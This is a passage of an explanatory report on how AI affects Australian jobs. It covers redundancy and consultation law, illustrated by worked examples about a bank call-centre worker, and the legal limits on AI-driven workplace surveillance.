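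A dispute sometimes reveals sooner whether AI caused job losses. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank said it no longer needed 45 call centre workers because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission and said that calls were increasing. AI was not yet doing the work, and the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong.

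Large announcements are also a poor sample of what AI does to jobs. An employer that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave doesn't have to announce it. Steel's account of NAB before October, when people moved between roles and no jobs were lost, would be consistent with this. Headlines about redundancies could therefore exaggerate AI's effect at companies like Qantas and miss it at companies that have only stopped hiring.

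### The robotaxi estimate

Donnelly's other example concerned job losses that haven't yet happened in Australia. The Transport Workers' Union estimated that up to 85,600 jobs would be lost and that $220 million in wages would be at risk "during early-stage rollout". Sugue quotes both figures from the testimony. They assume that robotaxis spread widely and that the government does nothing to protect drivers. The cause of these losses would be easier to identify than at NAB, because a driverless car that takes a fare has clearly replaced a driver. It's uncertain how many jobs would go, and when.

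The two figures can't describe the same stage of the robotaxi rollout, because $220 million divided by 85,600 jobs is about $2,570 a job, a few weeks' pay at most. Donnelly attached the wages figure to the early stage. "Up to 85,600" seems to be the maximum once robotaxis are everywhere.

One possible explanation for the smaller figure is that $220 million is one year's pay for the first 5 per cent of jobs lost. *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the union's submission to the committee asked the government to reserve 95 per cent of transport jobs for human drivers early in the rollout, and at least 85 per cent later. Losing the other 5 per cent of 85,600 jobs would mean 4,280 jobs, and $220 million divided among those is about $51,400 each, a believable year's pay for a driver. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and it conflicts with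 the fact that Donnelly was describing a rollout without protections, since the 95 per cent quota is a protection.

The $220 million could also be made up of smaller losses spread across many drivers who keep working. Something like that may be happening in Los Angeles, where Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, competes with human drivers. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise which found that ride-hailing drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as weaker demand or more people signing up to drive, but it suggests that drivers would lose income before they lost their jobs, and that a count of lost jobs would miss this early effect.

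The testimony Sugue quotes doesn't explain how the union calculated the larger figure, or whether it subtracts the new jobs cleaning, charging, repairing and remotely supervising robotaxis. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* describes a study that did consider new roles. Its researchers built a cost model from interviews, direct observation and data on existing taxi companies, and found that a switch to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. If the union's 85,600 counts every driving job in the affected services, and if the American proportions held in Australia, the net loss would still be between 49,000 and 65,000 jobs.

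The timing matters just as much, and Donnelly gave no dates. If 85,600 jobs disappeared within five years, that would be a crisis for people who drive for a living. Over 25 years, many of those drivers would have retired or changed jobs anyway. Australia has no robotaxi service yet. The federal government is still developing the law that would allow driverless cars on public roads, and Tesla's submission to a separate parliamentary inquiry gives 2029 as the law's expected start. Tesla wants trials in 2027, and Waymo, which already operates in London, Tokyo and many American cities, is also pushing for trials. The technology works, so the delay is mostly legal and could end fairly quickly.

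Tesla's forecast warrants the same caution as the union's. Tesla said that bringing the law forward by two years would save hundreds of lives and produce more than $10 billion in benefits, citing modelling by an industry association. Both organisations chose the effects that suited them. A government deciding how soon to introduce the law would have to weigh drivers' lost income against fewer road deaths.

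### What the employment statistics show

*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the federal employment department (DEWR), looks for AI's effect across the whole workforce. It takes estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI from Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser, and tracks several indicators for anything unusual. Exposure means roughly how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, not how much employers use it.

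DEWR found that the labour market as a whole remained resilient, as did employment outcomes for young workers and graduates. It also found that the mix of occupations wasn't changing faster than before, as it might if AI were pushing large numbers of people from some kinds of work into others. The unions can cite one finding, that conditions had softened in some occupations highly exposed to AI. But routine office work has been shrinking for decades in rich countries, so a decline in clerical jobs isn't in itself evidence that AI is the cause.

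This evidence is descriptive, and DEWR presents it that way. The department calls the future effect of AI highly uncertain and says AI could reduce or increase employment. Employment could rise because a cheaper service can attract more customers. If AI halves the cost of preparing a simple will, for example, a law firm may prepare three times as many and need more staff. In its 2025 study of generative AI, Jobs and Skills Australia likewise expected the technology to change more jobs than it eliminated.

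This evidence does not settle what happened at NAB. The cuts at the four companies total about 8,100 if every affected Canva employee is counted as an Australian who lost a job. That is less than 0.06 per cent of the more than 14 million people in Australia with jobs, and well within the margin of error of the monthly labour force survey. The national figures would look the same even if AI had caused every one of those losses. The statistics do count against the larger claim that AI is already destroying jobs across the economy.

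Donnelly was especially worried about young people joining the workforce, and the foreign evidence on them is mixed. The most worrying numbers come from the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, put a similar gap at 13 per cent, so the gap has grown if the two measures are comparable. The 2025 paper used payroll records and allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, so companies that were simply doing badly can't easily explain its result.

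A gap of 19 per cent can appear without any job losses. Suppose two groups of occupations each start with 100 young workers. If the exposed group stays at 100 and the other grows to 123, the exposed group is about 19 per cent behind. The gap is the same size if the exposed group falls to 81 and the other stays at 100, but then the exposed group employs 19 fewer young workers than it did. The researchers did not find widespread displacement, as the first half of the paper's title indicates.

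The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that in France, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Employers there seem to be keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. If Australian employers did the same, the first people harmed would be graduates who never got an interview, and unions would have no redundancies to show the committee as evidence.

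The Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must account for at least part of the decline.

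The results from all three countries are consistent with each other and with DEWR's. Young workers as a group can be doing fine while those who wanted to be junior programmers or bookkeepers struggle.

Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs is a sensible way to look for AI's effect because it removes influences that affect all jobs equally, but it doesn't remove those that affect the exposed jobs more for other reasons. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising sharply in many countries and technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The jobs most exposed to AI are also mostly office jobs, which are among the easiest to move overseas. Such a comparison could count the 850 Qantas positions being moved overseas as losses to AI.

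These studies also mostly cover a period when AI systems were much less capable than those employers could buy in late 2026, so a small effect up to now is weak evidence of a small effect in 2028. Researchers could do a better Australian study by using the wage reports employers already send the tax office every payday to follow hiring and departures at each firm. They would also need to know which AI systems each employer had adopted and when, but employers don't have to report that.

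## What must an employer already do before AI changes or removes jobs?

An Australian employer may replace staff with software, but it must discuss the change with them, notify the government and unions of large layoffs, look for other work for the people it no longer needs, and provide notice and redundancy pay. These rules apply to any major change, and none requires workers' consent.

An invented example shows how they work together. A bank has 40 support staff who answer customers' calls, and its executives want to replace them with a voice assistant. One of the staff, Mina, has worked there for seven years and earns $1,600 a week.

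### When consultation begins

The Banking, Finance and Insurance Award contains the usual award clause on consultation. The duty begins when an employer "makes a definite decision" to make a major change, including a change in technology, that is likely to have significant effects on employees. The employer must then notify the affected employees and any representatives, and start discussions with them as soon as practicable. The discussions must cover the change, its likely effects and ways to avoid or reduce the harm, and the employer must promptly consider what the employees say.

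So Mina's bank could compare suppliers, test a voice assistant and get the board's approval before telling her anything. By then it may have signed a contract and promised investors the savings, which leaves little to discuss except who loses their job and when. This is why the unions complain that the duty applies too late.

Significant effects include job losses, retraining, altered hours and fewer chances of promotion. Cutting 40 jobs counts, and so would keeping all 40 people but retraining them to supervise the assistant. Software that only makes people work faster or tracks them more closely might not count, because neither effect is on the list. In *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025), three members of the Fair Work Commission suggested that the list in awards was meant to be complete.

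The rule on rosters is stricter. An employer that "proposes" to change someone's regular roster or ordinary hours must consult while the change is still a proposal. If the bank wanted the assistant to take only the night calls and Mina to move to the day shift, it would have to hear her views before deciding, but it could decide to abolish her job before consulting her.

Mina's bank will probably have an enterprise agreement, and the Fair Work Act requires these agreements to include a consultation term. If an agreement lacks one, a model term written by the Commission applies. Under the current model term, in effect since 26 February 2025, the duty to consult starts once the employer has made a definite decision, as it does under the award. Unions can negotiate earlier consultation. According to McPherson, all the agreements the Finance Sector Union negotiates require management to consult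 before it makes final decisions about cuts and restructures. Mina may therefore be consulted earlier than the award requires. The complaint about late consultation is strongest in workplaces where no union has won such a clause.

When it wrote the model term, the Commission considered requiring employers to consult earlier. The ACTU and other unions argued that employees can influence a decision only before the employer makes it. The Commission thought there was "much to be said" for this view, and quoted a 2010 Federal Court judgment about the rail company QR Limited. Justice Logan contrasted telling people "this is what is going to be done" with asking "I'm thinking of doing this; what have you got to say about that?" Logan held that only the second is consultation, though it gives the people consulted no veto.

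Employer groups all opposed the idea. They argued that nobody would know when a proposal had become firm enough to trigger the duty, that early consultation would hinder business planning, and that it would conflict with public companies' disclosure obligations. They also pointed out that the "definite decision" wording was long established. It dates from a test case that unions brought in the 1980s.

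The Commission kept the current wording "at this stage" because it had a February deadline and wanted to hear evidence about the consequences of a change and consider what it would mean for existing agreements. It said it would return to the question later in 2025. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Fair Work (Model Terms) Determination 2025* (2025) was still in force in its original form in August 2026.

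### Does the employer have to say that AI is the reason?

Under the award, the employer must give affected employees, in writing, all relevant information about the change, including its nature and expected effects. Mina's bank could hardly describe the nature of this change without mentioning the voice assistant. But the award doesn't expressly require an employer to explain why it is restructuring. If an employer presents its cuts as a general restructure, staff might never learn that it was cutting jobs to pay for AI. Employers may also withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be against their interests.

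The Fair Work Commission's model term for agreements goes further. The employer must give the "reasons or justification" for the change in writing, so an employer whose reason is AI has to say so. The employer must also take reasonable steps to tell staff the outcome and how it considered their views. The Commission included reasons because employees who know the employer's aim may be able to suggest another way to achieve it. If Mina's bank wanted shorter waiting times, for example, her union could propose that the assistant handle only balance inquiries.

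The model term has its own exception for confidential or commercially sensitive information. A bank might use it to withhold the supplier's price or the results of its tests, though a union would need those results to judge whether the assistant can do the job. The term applies only where an agreement has no valid consultation clause of its own, and the requirement to give reasons applies only to agreements that employers put to a vote after the new rules began. So NAB's duty to say whether AI was behind its cuts depends partly on the wording of its agreement.

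### Notice of large layoffs

Further duties apply when an employer decides to dismiss 15 or more people. My Business, an advice service for employers, explains that the employer must notify Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, in writing if its reasons are economic, technological, structural or similar. The employer must also notify and consult any union with a member among those being dismissed, if the employer could reasonably be expected to know about the membership.

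Both duties would apply to Mina's bank, though neither would apply to a decision to dismiss only 14 people. The Act requires each notice to give the reasons for the dismissals, the number and categories of employees affected, and the timing. This gives the union a right to a reason even if its agreement doesn't. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail the reason needs, and an employer might try to satisfy it with a phrase like "technological change".

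The penalties are limited too. According to the National Retail Association's *Redundancies Additional Obligations to Notify* (2018), a court can fine an employer for not notifying Centrelink and can order the employer not to dismiss the employees except on terms the court sets. It cannot grant an injunction that bans the dismissals entirely.

### Redeployment and "genuine redundancy"

Unfair dismissal law puts pressure on employers to find new jobs for people they no longer need, although no section of the Act directly requires it. A dismissed employee has 21 days to apply to the Commission, which can order reinstatement or compensation if the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. The claim fails if the employer can show that the dismissal was a "genuine redundancy", even if the result is harsh.

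The Law Handbook SA, a South Australian legal guide, lists three conditions for a genuine redundancy. The employer must no longer need anyone to do the job, must have complied with any consultation duty in the award or agreement, and must have had no reasonable way to redeploy the employee.

An employer that has actually automated a job will usually meet the first condition, because "anyone" means a person, not a machine. When the government introduced the Act, its explanatory notes used the example of a machine taking over an employee's job to show a change that could lead to redundancy. The employer doesn't have to show the Commission that automating the job was wise.

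The second condition applies only if the employer had a duty to consult. In *Vilija Burneikis v NGS Super Pty Limited* (2023), the Fair Work Commission found that cutting one superannuation fund employee's job had not triggered the award's duty to consult, and her claim failed. Cutting forty jobs is much more likely than cutting one to count as a major change.

The third condition doesn't guarantee anyone a vacant job either. David Kelly, a projects officer at the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union, lost a claim against the union even though another position was available, because the Fair Work Commission accepted the union's reasons for not giving it to him. The decision, *David Kelly v Automotive, Food, Metals, Engineering, Printing and Kindred Industries Union* (2023), describes genuine redundancy as "a complete defence".

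The main recent authority on redeployment is the High Court of Australia's *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025). The company restructured its coal mine in 2020. It dismissed 90 employees and cut its use of contractors by 40 per cent, according to Chambers' *Thinking ahead in redundancy situations*. It still used contractors for some work, and 22 of the former employees argued that it should have given that work to them. The Fair Work Commission agreed, and the High Court unanimously dismissed the company's appeal in August 2025.

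An employer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it had no vacancies. The Commission may ask whether the employer could reasonably have made work available by changing how it used its workforce, including by relying less on contractors. According to LSJ's *High Court expands FWC’s remit to survey redeployment counterfactuals*, the Commission can examine the employer's operational policies and labour practices in doing so.

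The ruling doesn't mean employees always come before contractors. Mondaq's *Employees over contractors* describes facts that favoured the miners: the contracting firms supplied labour as needed, one of their contracts was about to expire, the company had no policy of preferring contractors, and it had ongoing work it hadn't allocated. An employer with several years left on a contract for specialised work would have a better defence.

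If Mina's bank pays an outside call centre to take overflow calls, she could use this ruling to argue that the bank should have given her those calls. The ruling would help her much less if the voice assistant took every call, because the case was about work that the company still paid people to do. Requiring a bank to turn off its software so that a person could have the job back would go much further.

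### Notice and redundancy pay

If the bank has no other job for Mina, it owes her at least four weeks' notice, because she has worked there for more than five years. It would owe her a fifth week if she were over 45. It can let her work through the notice period or pay her $6,400 instead. While she works out her notice, the award gives her up to a day off on full pay to look for another job.

Redundancy pay comes on top of this. Under section 119 of the Act, reproduced in AustLII's *Fair Work Act 2009 (No. 28, 2009)* (2009), the amount depends on length of service. Someone with at least seven but less than eight years gets 13 weeks' pay, which for Mina is $20,800. The calculation uses base pay for ordinary hours, excluding overtime and allowances. With four weeks' notice, the total is $27,200 before tax.

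The scale starts at four weeks' pay after one year, reaches 16 weeks after nine, and drops to 12 weeks after ten. On Mina's wage, a colleague with nine years' service would get $25,600 and one with ten years would get $19,200. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Notice of termination and redundancy pay* notes that the drop follows a 2004 test case. The reasoning was that people with ten years' service can usually get long service leave as well.

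If the bank finds Mina other acceptable employment, it can ask the Commission to reduce her redundancy pay, even to nothing. An employer that can't afford the full amount can also apply. If Mina took a lower-paid job at the bank, the bank would have to give her the same notice as for a dismissal or make up the difference in pay for the notice period.

If everyone in the team had Mina's wage and length of service, the bank would owe $832,000 in redundancy pay, a quarter of the team's annual wages of about $3.3 million. These payments give people some time to find work, but they are unlikely to stop an employer from cutting the jobs if its voice assistant really can replace the team. Many large employers' agreements provide more than the minimum redundancy pay.

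### When the employer consults badly

On 1 December, Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reported a recent Commission case about a redundancy that the employer blamed partly on AI. The worker was a contracts administrator at LVL80, a Sydney company that supplies tower cranes and hoists. In late 2025 the company met with him once, for at most 30 minutes, and said that AI could do some of his work. It had three vacancies, and he was interested in one even though it paid much less, but LVL80 decided he was unsuitable and dismissed him the same day.

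The worker argued that negotiating with clients took commercial judgement and couldn't be fully automated, and that colleagues were now doing much of his old job. Employers often redistribute duties after a redundancy, which is lawful, so the second point didn't decide the case. He won because Commissioner Sarah McKinnon found that the company had effectively decided to dismiss him before consulting, and that it could have given him the vacant sales and operations job. The Commission awarded him almost $18,000, about six weeks' salary.

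So the case doesn't make it unlawful to replace someone with AI. LVL80 might well have won if it had talked to the worker properly and had no suitable vacancy.

The Commission took a similar view in August 2026 in a case that did not involve AI. The lender Prospa had merged two cybersecurity jobs into one and given an employee until 4 pm the next day to apply for the new position. Deputy President Tony Slevin found that the employee had no chance to seek a change, a delay or a better termination package. "This was not consultation; it was an ultimatum," Slevin wrote, as quoted in Information Age's *Cybersecurity worker wins $56k over flawed redundancy* (2026). Slevin also found that a conflict between the two employees had influenced the decision to dismiss both.

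The award lets an employer decide first and consult afterwards. These rulings are consistent with it if the employer's definite decision is about the change and not yet about each person. Mina's bank can decide to introduce the voice assistant before it speaks to her. But if it has also settled that she is leaving, when, and on what terms, she has nothing left to influence, and the bank risks losing the genuine redundancy defence.

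An employer that loses that defence can still win the case, because the Fair Work Commission must also decide whether the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. In a 2025 case against Classic Sports Industries, the Commission found against the employer on both questions and ordered it to pay Jacqueline Taylor $23,586.58. The Act caps compensation at 26 weeks' pay, with a lower cap for people on high salaries.

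Plenty of employers win. Santhebennur (2026), in *Accountant loses unfair dismissal claim, FWC rules ‘genuine redundancy’*, reported one such result in late November.

### The Commonwealth Bank reversal

The central question in the 2025 dispute over the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot was whether the bank still needed people to do the jobs it was cutting. In late July it had announced cuts to 90 jobs, including 45 customer service jobs that it linked to the bot (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). Union members said managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to handle calls that the bot was supposed to have reduced, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. If they were right, the bank still needed the work done, so the jobs weren't redundant.

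With the dispute before the Commission, the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 roles on 21 August, after a three-week review. These were half of the cuts it had announced in July. In a statement quoted by Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It also offered staff redeployment or a voluntary exit.

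The law helped mainly by letting the union make the bank defend its claim about the number of calls before a tribunal, where the bank could lose. The bank gave way without waiting for a ruling, four days before the next hearing, which was due on 25 August according to a notice to members from McPherson.

Publicity must have mattered too. The bank had told the public that a bot was reducing its staff's workload while it was asking them to work overtime. The union credited pressure from employees, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Nobody outside the bank can say whether the hearing or the embarrassment mattered more, and each probably made the other worse.

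The staff also knew how many calls were coming in because they were answering them, an advantage many workers lack. People who check loan documents in a back office might not know whether the new software was reducing the total workload, and the consultation rules might not entitle them to the figures.

### AI clauses in enterprise agreements

The AI clauses that the Finance Sector Union has won at Cbus and Insignia are as enforceable as a clause on pay, but their wording determines how much they add to existing law. An employer that promised to consult before choosing an AI system, or to offer retraining before cutting any jobs, would be going beyond the award. A promise to use AI responsibly would add very little, because a breach would be hard to prove.

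A badly drafted AI clause could leave workers worse off. Under the Commission's model term, the usual consultation steps don't apply to a major change if another term of the agreement provides for that change. A short clause on how the employer would introduce AI might therefore replace the fuller procedure. A union could avoid this by having the clause state that it applies in addition to the consultation term.

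### Small businesses and contractors

Mina would have weaker rights if she did the same work for a business with fewer than 15 employees, and weaker still if she were an independent contractor.

| | Employee of the bank | Employee of a small business | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on major change | Yes | Yes, if an award or agreement applies | Only if the contract provides for it |
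| Minimum notice | 4 weeks ($6,400) | 4 weeks ($6,400) | Whatever the contract provides |
| Redundancy pay | 13 weeks ($20,800) | Usually none | None |
| Unfair dismissal claim | After 6 months' service | After 12 months' service | No |

A small business can also defend a dismissal by showing that it followed the Small Business Fair Dismissal Code, a shorter set of rules. In the Fair Work Commission case *Anne Maree Greaves v IAA Group Holdings Pty Ltd* (2024), the employer relied on both the code and genuine redundancy. Some employees of large businesses also don't get redundancy pay, including casuals, people with less than a year's service and people hired for a fixed period or a season.

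A contractor may instead be able to apply to the Commission if the contract contains an unfair term. HRD's *Fair Work Commission rule changes proposed for Australia's workplaces* (2026) reports that new rules would require applicants to attach the contract. Applying could help someone whose contract lets the bank end it without notice, but it doesn't provide redundancy pay.

A worker called a contractor may still legally be an employee. Stewart (2025), in *Supplement for Stewart’s Guide to Employment Law*, describes two High Court decisions in February 2022 that "radically changed" how courts decide who is an employee. Under those decisions, courts looked mainly at the written contract, which made it easier for a business to avoid employing people. Parliament has since changed the test for most purposes under the Fair Work Act, so the Commission and the courts also look at how the relationship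 works in practice. If the bank set a contractor's shifts, supervised her calls and treated her just like Mina, the contractor could argue that she was an employee and claim the $20,800.

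## How far may employers monitor workers and use their data?

Australian employers may log their employees' keystrokes and read their work emails, usually without needing their consent. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory require employers to tell staff first. Most other states and territories require less, and the federal Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' records about their own staff.

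### The tools, and what AI adds

*Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the workplace monitoring tools on sale in Australia. Some software records every keystroke, captures the screen, or scans emails and chat messages. Phones, vehicles, desk sensors and wearable devices show where workers are and when they take breaks. Webcams and body cameras film them, fingerprint and face scans identify them, and smartwatches collect data on their health.

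Employers have had many of these tools for years, but no supervisor had time to watch a thousand hours of screen recordings or read every email. AI can review all of it and score each worker, or send an alert when something looks unusual. Teramind, an American monitoring program used in Australia, can alert a manager when someone visits a job-listing site or writes an email that the software classes as angry. The University of Melbourne paper *Slippery Slope* points out that AI can also combine records from several sources to predict employees' behaviour and preferences.

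The scores are often less reliable than the records behind them. The Finance Sector Union told a parliamentary inquiry about a member who remarked during a recorded conversation that "unfortunately it's been really rainy lately". The software suggested that the conversation was negative. A keystroke count is accurate, but it is a weak measure of the quality of anyone's work. *The Future of Work*, from a House of Representatives committee, describes keystrokes as a poor proxy for productivity in its chapter *Data, privacy and surveillance*. Long gaps in typing may be more informative than high counts. The insurer IAG relied on keystroke records when it dismissed a consultant who worked from home, and the Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal in 2023.

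Monitoring at home can also record people who don't work for the employer. In August 2025 the media reported that Safetrac, a compliance training company in Victoria, had installed Teramind monitoring software on the laptops of staff working from home and used it to record sound without telling them. The recordings ran for up to ten hours a day over two months. The software could capture family conversations and confidential discussions with clients.

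### The Human Technology Institute's report

The institute published its full report, *Drawing the Line*, on 20 October 2026. *Surveillance Creep*, the March paper that preceded it, invited unions, industry, civil society and governments to comment on the institute's ideas for reform. The October report draws on a review of the law, unions' accounts of particular workplaces, and a poll by the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation and the research company Talbot Mills.

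The News International's *Australian employers using AI to track workers without their knowledge, report warns* (2026) recounts two of the cases. A fast-food chain allegedly put cameras in changing rooms to stop staff using their phones. The allegation gives some support to the question about changerooms that Donnelly passed on to the committee. In the other case, a supermarket cashier received a final written warning after an AI system found an error rate of 0.18 per cent, or roughly one item in 533. The federal employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, described a similar case in a July speech, in which a system generated a warning for a worker with 20 years' service over a couple of wrongly scanned items.

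Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports two more cases. The Australian Workers' Union described a distribution centre that monitored workers second by second, including their toilet breaks. Some reportedly had panic attacks before going in. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the state's peak union body, described a young worker who resigned without another job to go to after her employer made her stay on Zoom all through her working day.

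Ed Santow, the institute's co-director and a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, gave evidence to the committee that week. He said AI was "supercharging an extraordinary rise in the surveillance of workers". He told the hearing that "all too often" workers in every sector were under almost constant surveillance on their work or personal devices, and that this was causing real harm. The unions' cases are good evidence of harm in some workplaces, but the claim that surveillance is rising depends on the surveys, which are much harder to interpret.

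Most of the results below come from surveys cited by Farthing and colleagues. The Centre for Future Work produced the oldest result, which comes from an article in *Progress in Political Economy*.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Work, 2018 | Working Australians | 70% said their workplace used electronic surveillance |
| Capterra, 2020 | Business leaders | 59% used software to monitor employees |
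| Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2021 | Employers | 91% used software to monitor remote workers' locations |
| National Tertiary Education Union, 2024 | 455 members in Victoria | 53% reported surveillance |
| Victorian Trades Hall Council, 2024 | Union members | 61% knew of surveillance at their workplace |
| Minderoo Foundation, 2026 | More than 2,000 Australians | 9% knew of monitoring at their own workplace |

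The results range from 9 to 91 per cent largely because the surveys asked different people different questions. The 2018 survey counted video cameras and swipe cards, which many people would not consider AI monitoring. The 2021 figure dates from the pandemic, when many office staff were working from home, and it counts employers rather than workers. The Minderoo figure measures what people know, so it could mean that monitoring is rare or that employers hide it well.

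All six surveys rely on what people said about their workplaces, and none included an inspection of an employer's systems. They also can't show whether monitoring has grown, or how fast, because no two used the same question in different years. Santow may well be right that it has grown, since the tools are cheaper and more people work from home.

### Does monitoring raise output or harm health?

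Employers say they monitor workers to protect property and confidential information, keep systems secure, meet legal obligations, prevent accidents and improve performance. Some of these reasons are hard to dispute. A mine operator that tracks its workers' locations can find them after a collapse. A Victorian parliamentary inquiry accepted that surveillance was legitimate for managing fatigue and preventing fraud and theft, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

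Workers draw similar distinctions. In the Minderoo poll, 69 per cent accepted monitoring to protect company property and 68 per cent for health and safety, but only 44 per cent to track productivity. About seven in ten were concerned about sound recording, live screen monitoring, location tracking and emotion recognition.

The case for monitoring to raise output is weaker. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the psychologists Siegel, König and Lazar pooled results from earlier research, covering 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. The correlation between electronic monitoring and performance was -0.01, which is practically zero. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (-0.10) and slightly more misconduct such as rule breaking (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people.

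Results vary widely around that average. In *Cleaning House* (2015), the management researchers Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to flag suspected theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, apparently because staff who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. But restaurants have an unusually good measure of output in their sales. A policy officer's work has no comparable measure, and software that counts the officer's emails may reward looking busy.

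The small average effect on stress is compatible with the severe cases unions describe, because a study of monitoring can cover anything from occasional call recording to a timer on every task. Farthing and colleagues report that people react worse to monitoring when its purpose is vague, the process is secret, or it concerns their thoughts, feelings, bodies or location. Pressure to keep up with a target can also cause injuries directly. Woolworths gave warehouse workers instructions through headsets and scored them against a standard speed, and anyone below 100 per cent could be disciplined. Anger at the system contributed to a strike by more than 1,500 workers in November 2024, which cost the company an estimated $140 million in profit.

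Safety law can therefore be a reason for or against monitoring. WorkSafe Victoria, the state's safety regulator, treats surveillance as both a mental health hazard and a way to control other risks, as Searling (2026) explains to employers in *Workplace surveillance*. For example, a camera that detects a truck driver falling asleep could help prevent a crash but also harm the driver's mental health.

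### One laptop, two cities

Suppose Mina, the bank worker from the earlier example, works from home in Sydney on the bank's laptop, and the bank wants to log her keystrokes. New South Wales's Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 requires the bank to give her at least 14 days' written notice. The notice must specify the kind of surveillance, how it will work, when it will start, whether it will be continuous, and how long it will last. The bank must also have a policy on computer surveillance and make her aware of it.

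Once the bank has done this, it can start monitoring Mina. She has no right to refuse, and the bank doesn't have to show that it needs the data. Because it owns the laptop, it can even log what she types on it in the evening. To monitor her secretly, the bank would need a magistrate's permission, which is available only for finding out whether she is doing something unlawful at work. The maximum fine for monitoring her without proper notice is $5,500.

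The ACT's Workplace Privacy Act 2011 also requires 14 days' notice and adds a duty to consult workers in good faith. It covers contractors as well as employees. Both acts ban surveillance in places such as toilets and changerooms. They are the country's strongest workplace surveillance laws, but they are old. In 2022 a New South Wales parliamentary committee said the state's law had left employers "unchecked and unchallenged", according to Information Age's *Worker surveillance tech is outpacing outdated NSW laws*.

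Suppose Mina moves to Brisbane and keeps the same job, laptop and software. Queensland has no workplace surveillance act. Its Invasion of Privacy Act 1971 deals with devices that listen to private conversations, so it could stop the bank from secretly recording Mina talking to her partner, but it doesn't cover her typing. No Queensland law requires the bank to give her 14 days' notice of keystroke logging or to have a policy on it.

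The other states and the Northern Territory rely mainly on general surveillance laws, which restrict anyone's use of listening devices and, in most of these jurisdictions, cameras and trackers. Victoria's law also bans cameras and listening devices in workplace toilets and changerooms. These laws do little to stop employers from monitoring their own computers.

Mina still has some protection in Brisbane. Work health and safety law requires the bank to manage harm from constant monitoring, and her enterprise agreement may restrict surveillance. Since June 2025 she has also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy that was intentional or reckless. But the law firm Macpherson Kelley notes that a clear monitoring policy weakens an employee's claim, because the employee can less easily argue that they expected privacy. Tse (2025), in *HR's role in addressing concerns over AI surveillance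 in the workplace*, reports that the advice service Working Women Queensland and the law firm Wotton Kearney believe some AI monitoring may already breach employment and human rights law, though this is little help to workers who don't know they are being monitored.

### The employee records exemption

The federal Privacy Act applies in both cities. It exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, but Mina's bank is large enough to be covered. The Act limits how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information, and normally lets people see and correct the information held about them. But it exempts what a private employer does with the records it keeps on its current and former staff, as long as this is directly connected with their employment. Such records include information about performance, conduct, hours, pay and health.

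Mina's keystroke log would probably count once the bank used it to manage her work. The bank could then rank her against her colleagues, and she would have no right under the Act to see the log or have mistakes in it corrected.

The exemption doesn't cover job applicants, contractors, federal agencies, or software suppliers that hold the data themselves. It also doesn't cover uses unrelated to the job, such as selling staff members' addresses to a marketing company.

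The employee records exemption may not cover the collection of new information. In 2019 a full bench of the Fair Work Commission ruled in favour of Jeremy Lee, whom a Queensland sawmill had dismissed for refusing to scan his fingerprint when he started and finished work. The bench held that the exemption applies to records an employer already has, not to obtaining them. Fingerprint data is also "sensitive information", which generally needs consent, and the bench doubted that consent given under threat of dismissal would be genuine.

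Keystrokes are usually not sensitive information, so this ruling wouldn't let Mina veto their collection. But it would require the bank to collect them fairly, have a reasonable need for them, and take reasonable steps to tell her. Secret logging in Brisbane could therefore breach federal law even though Queensland has no notice rule. The ruling doesn't bind a court or the privacy regulator, and it leaves the bank mostly free to use the log once it exists.

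### The "fair and reasonable" test

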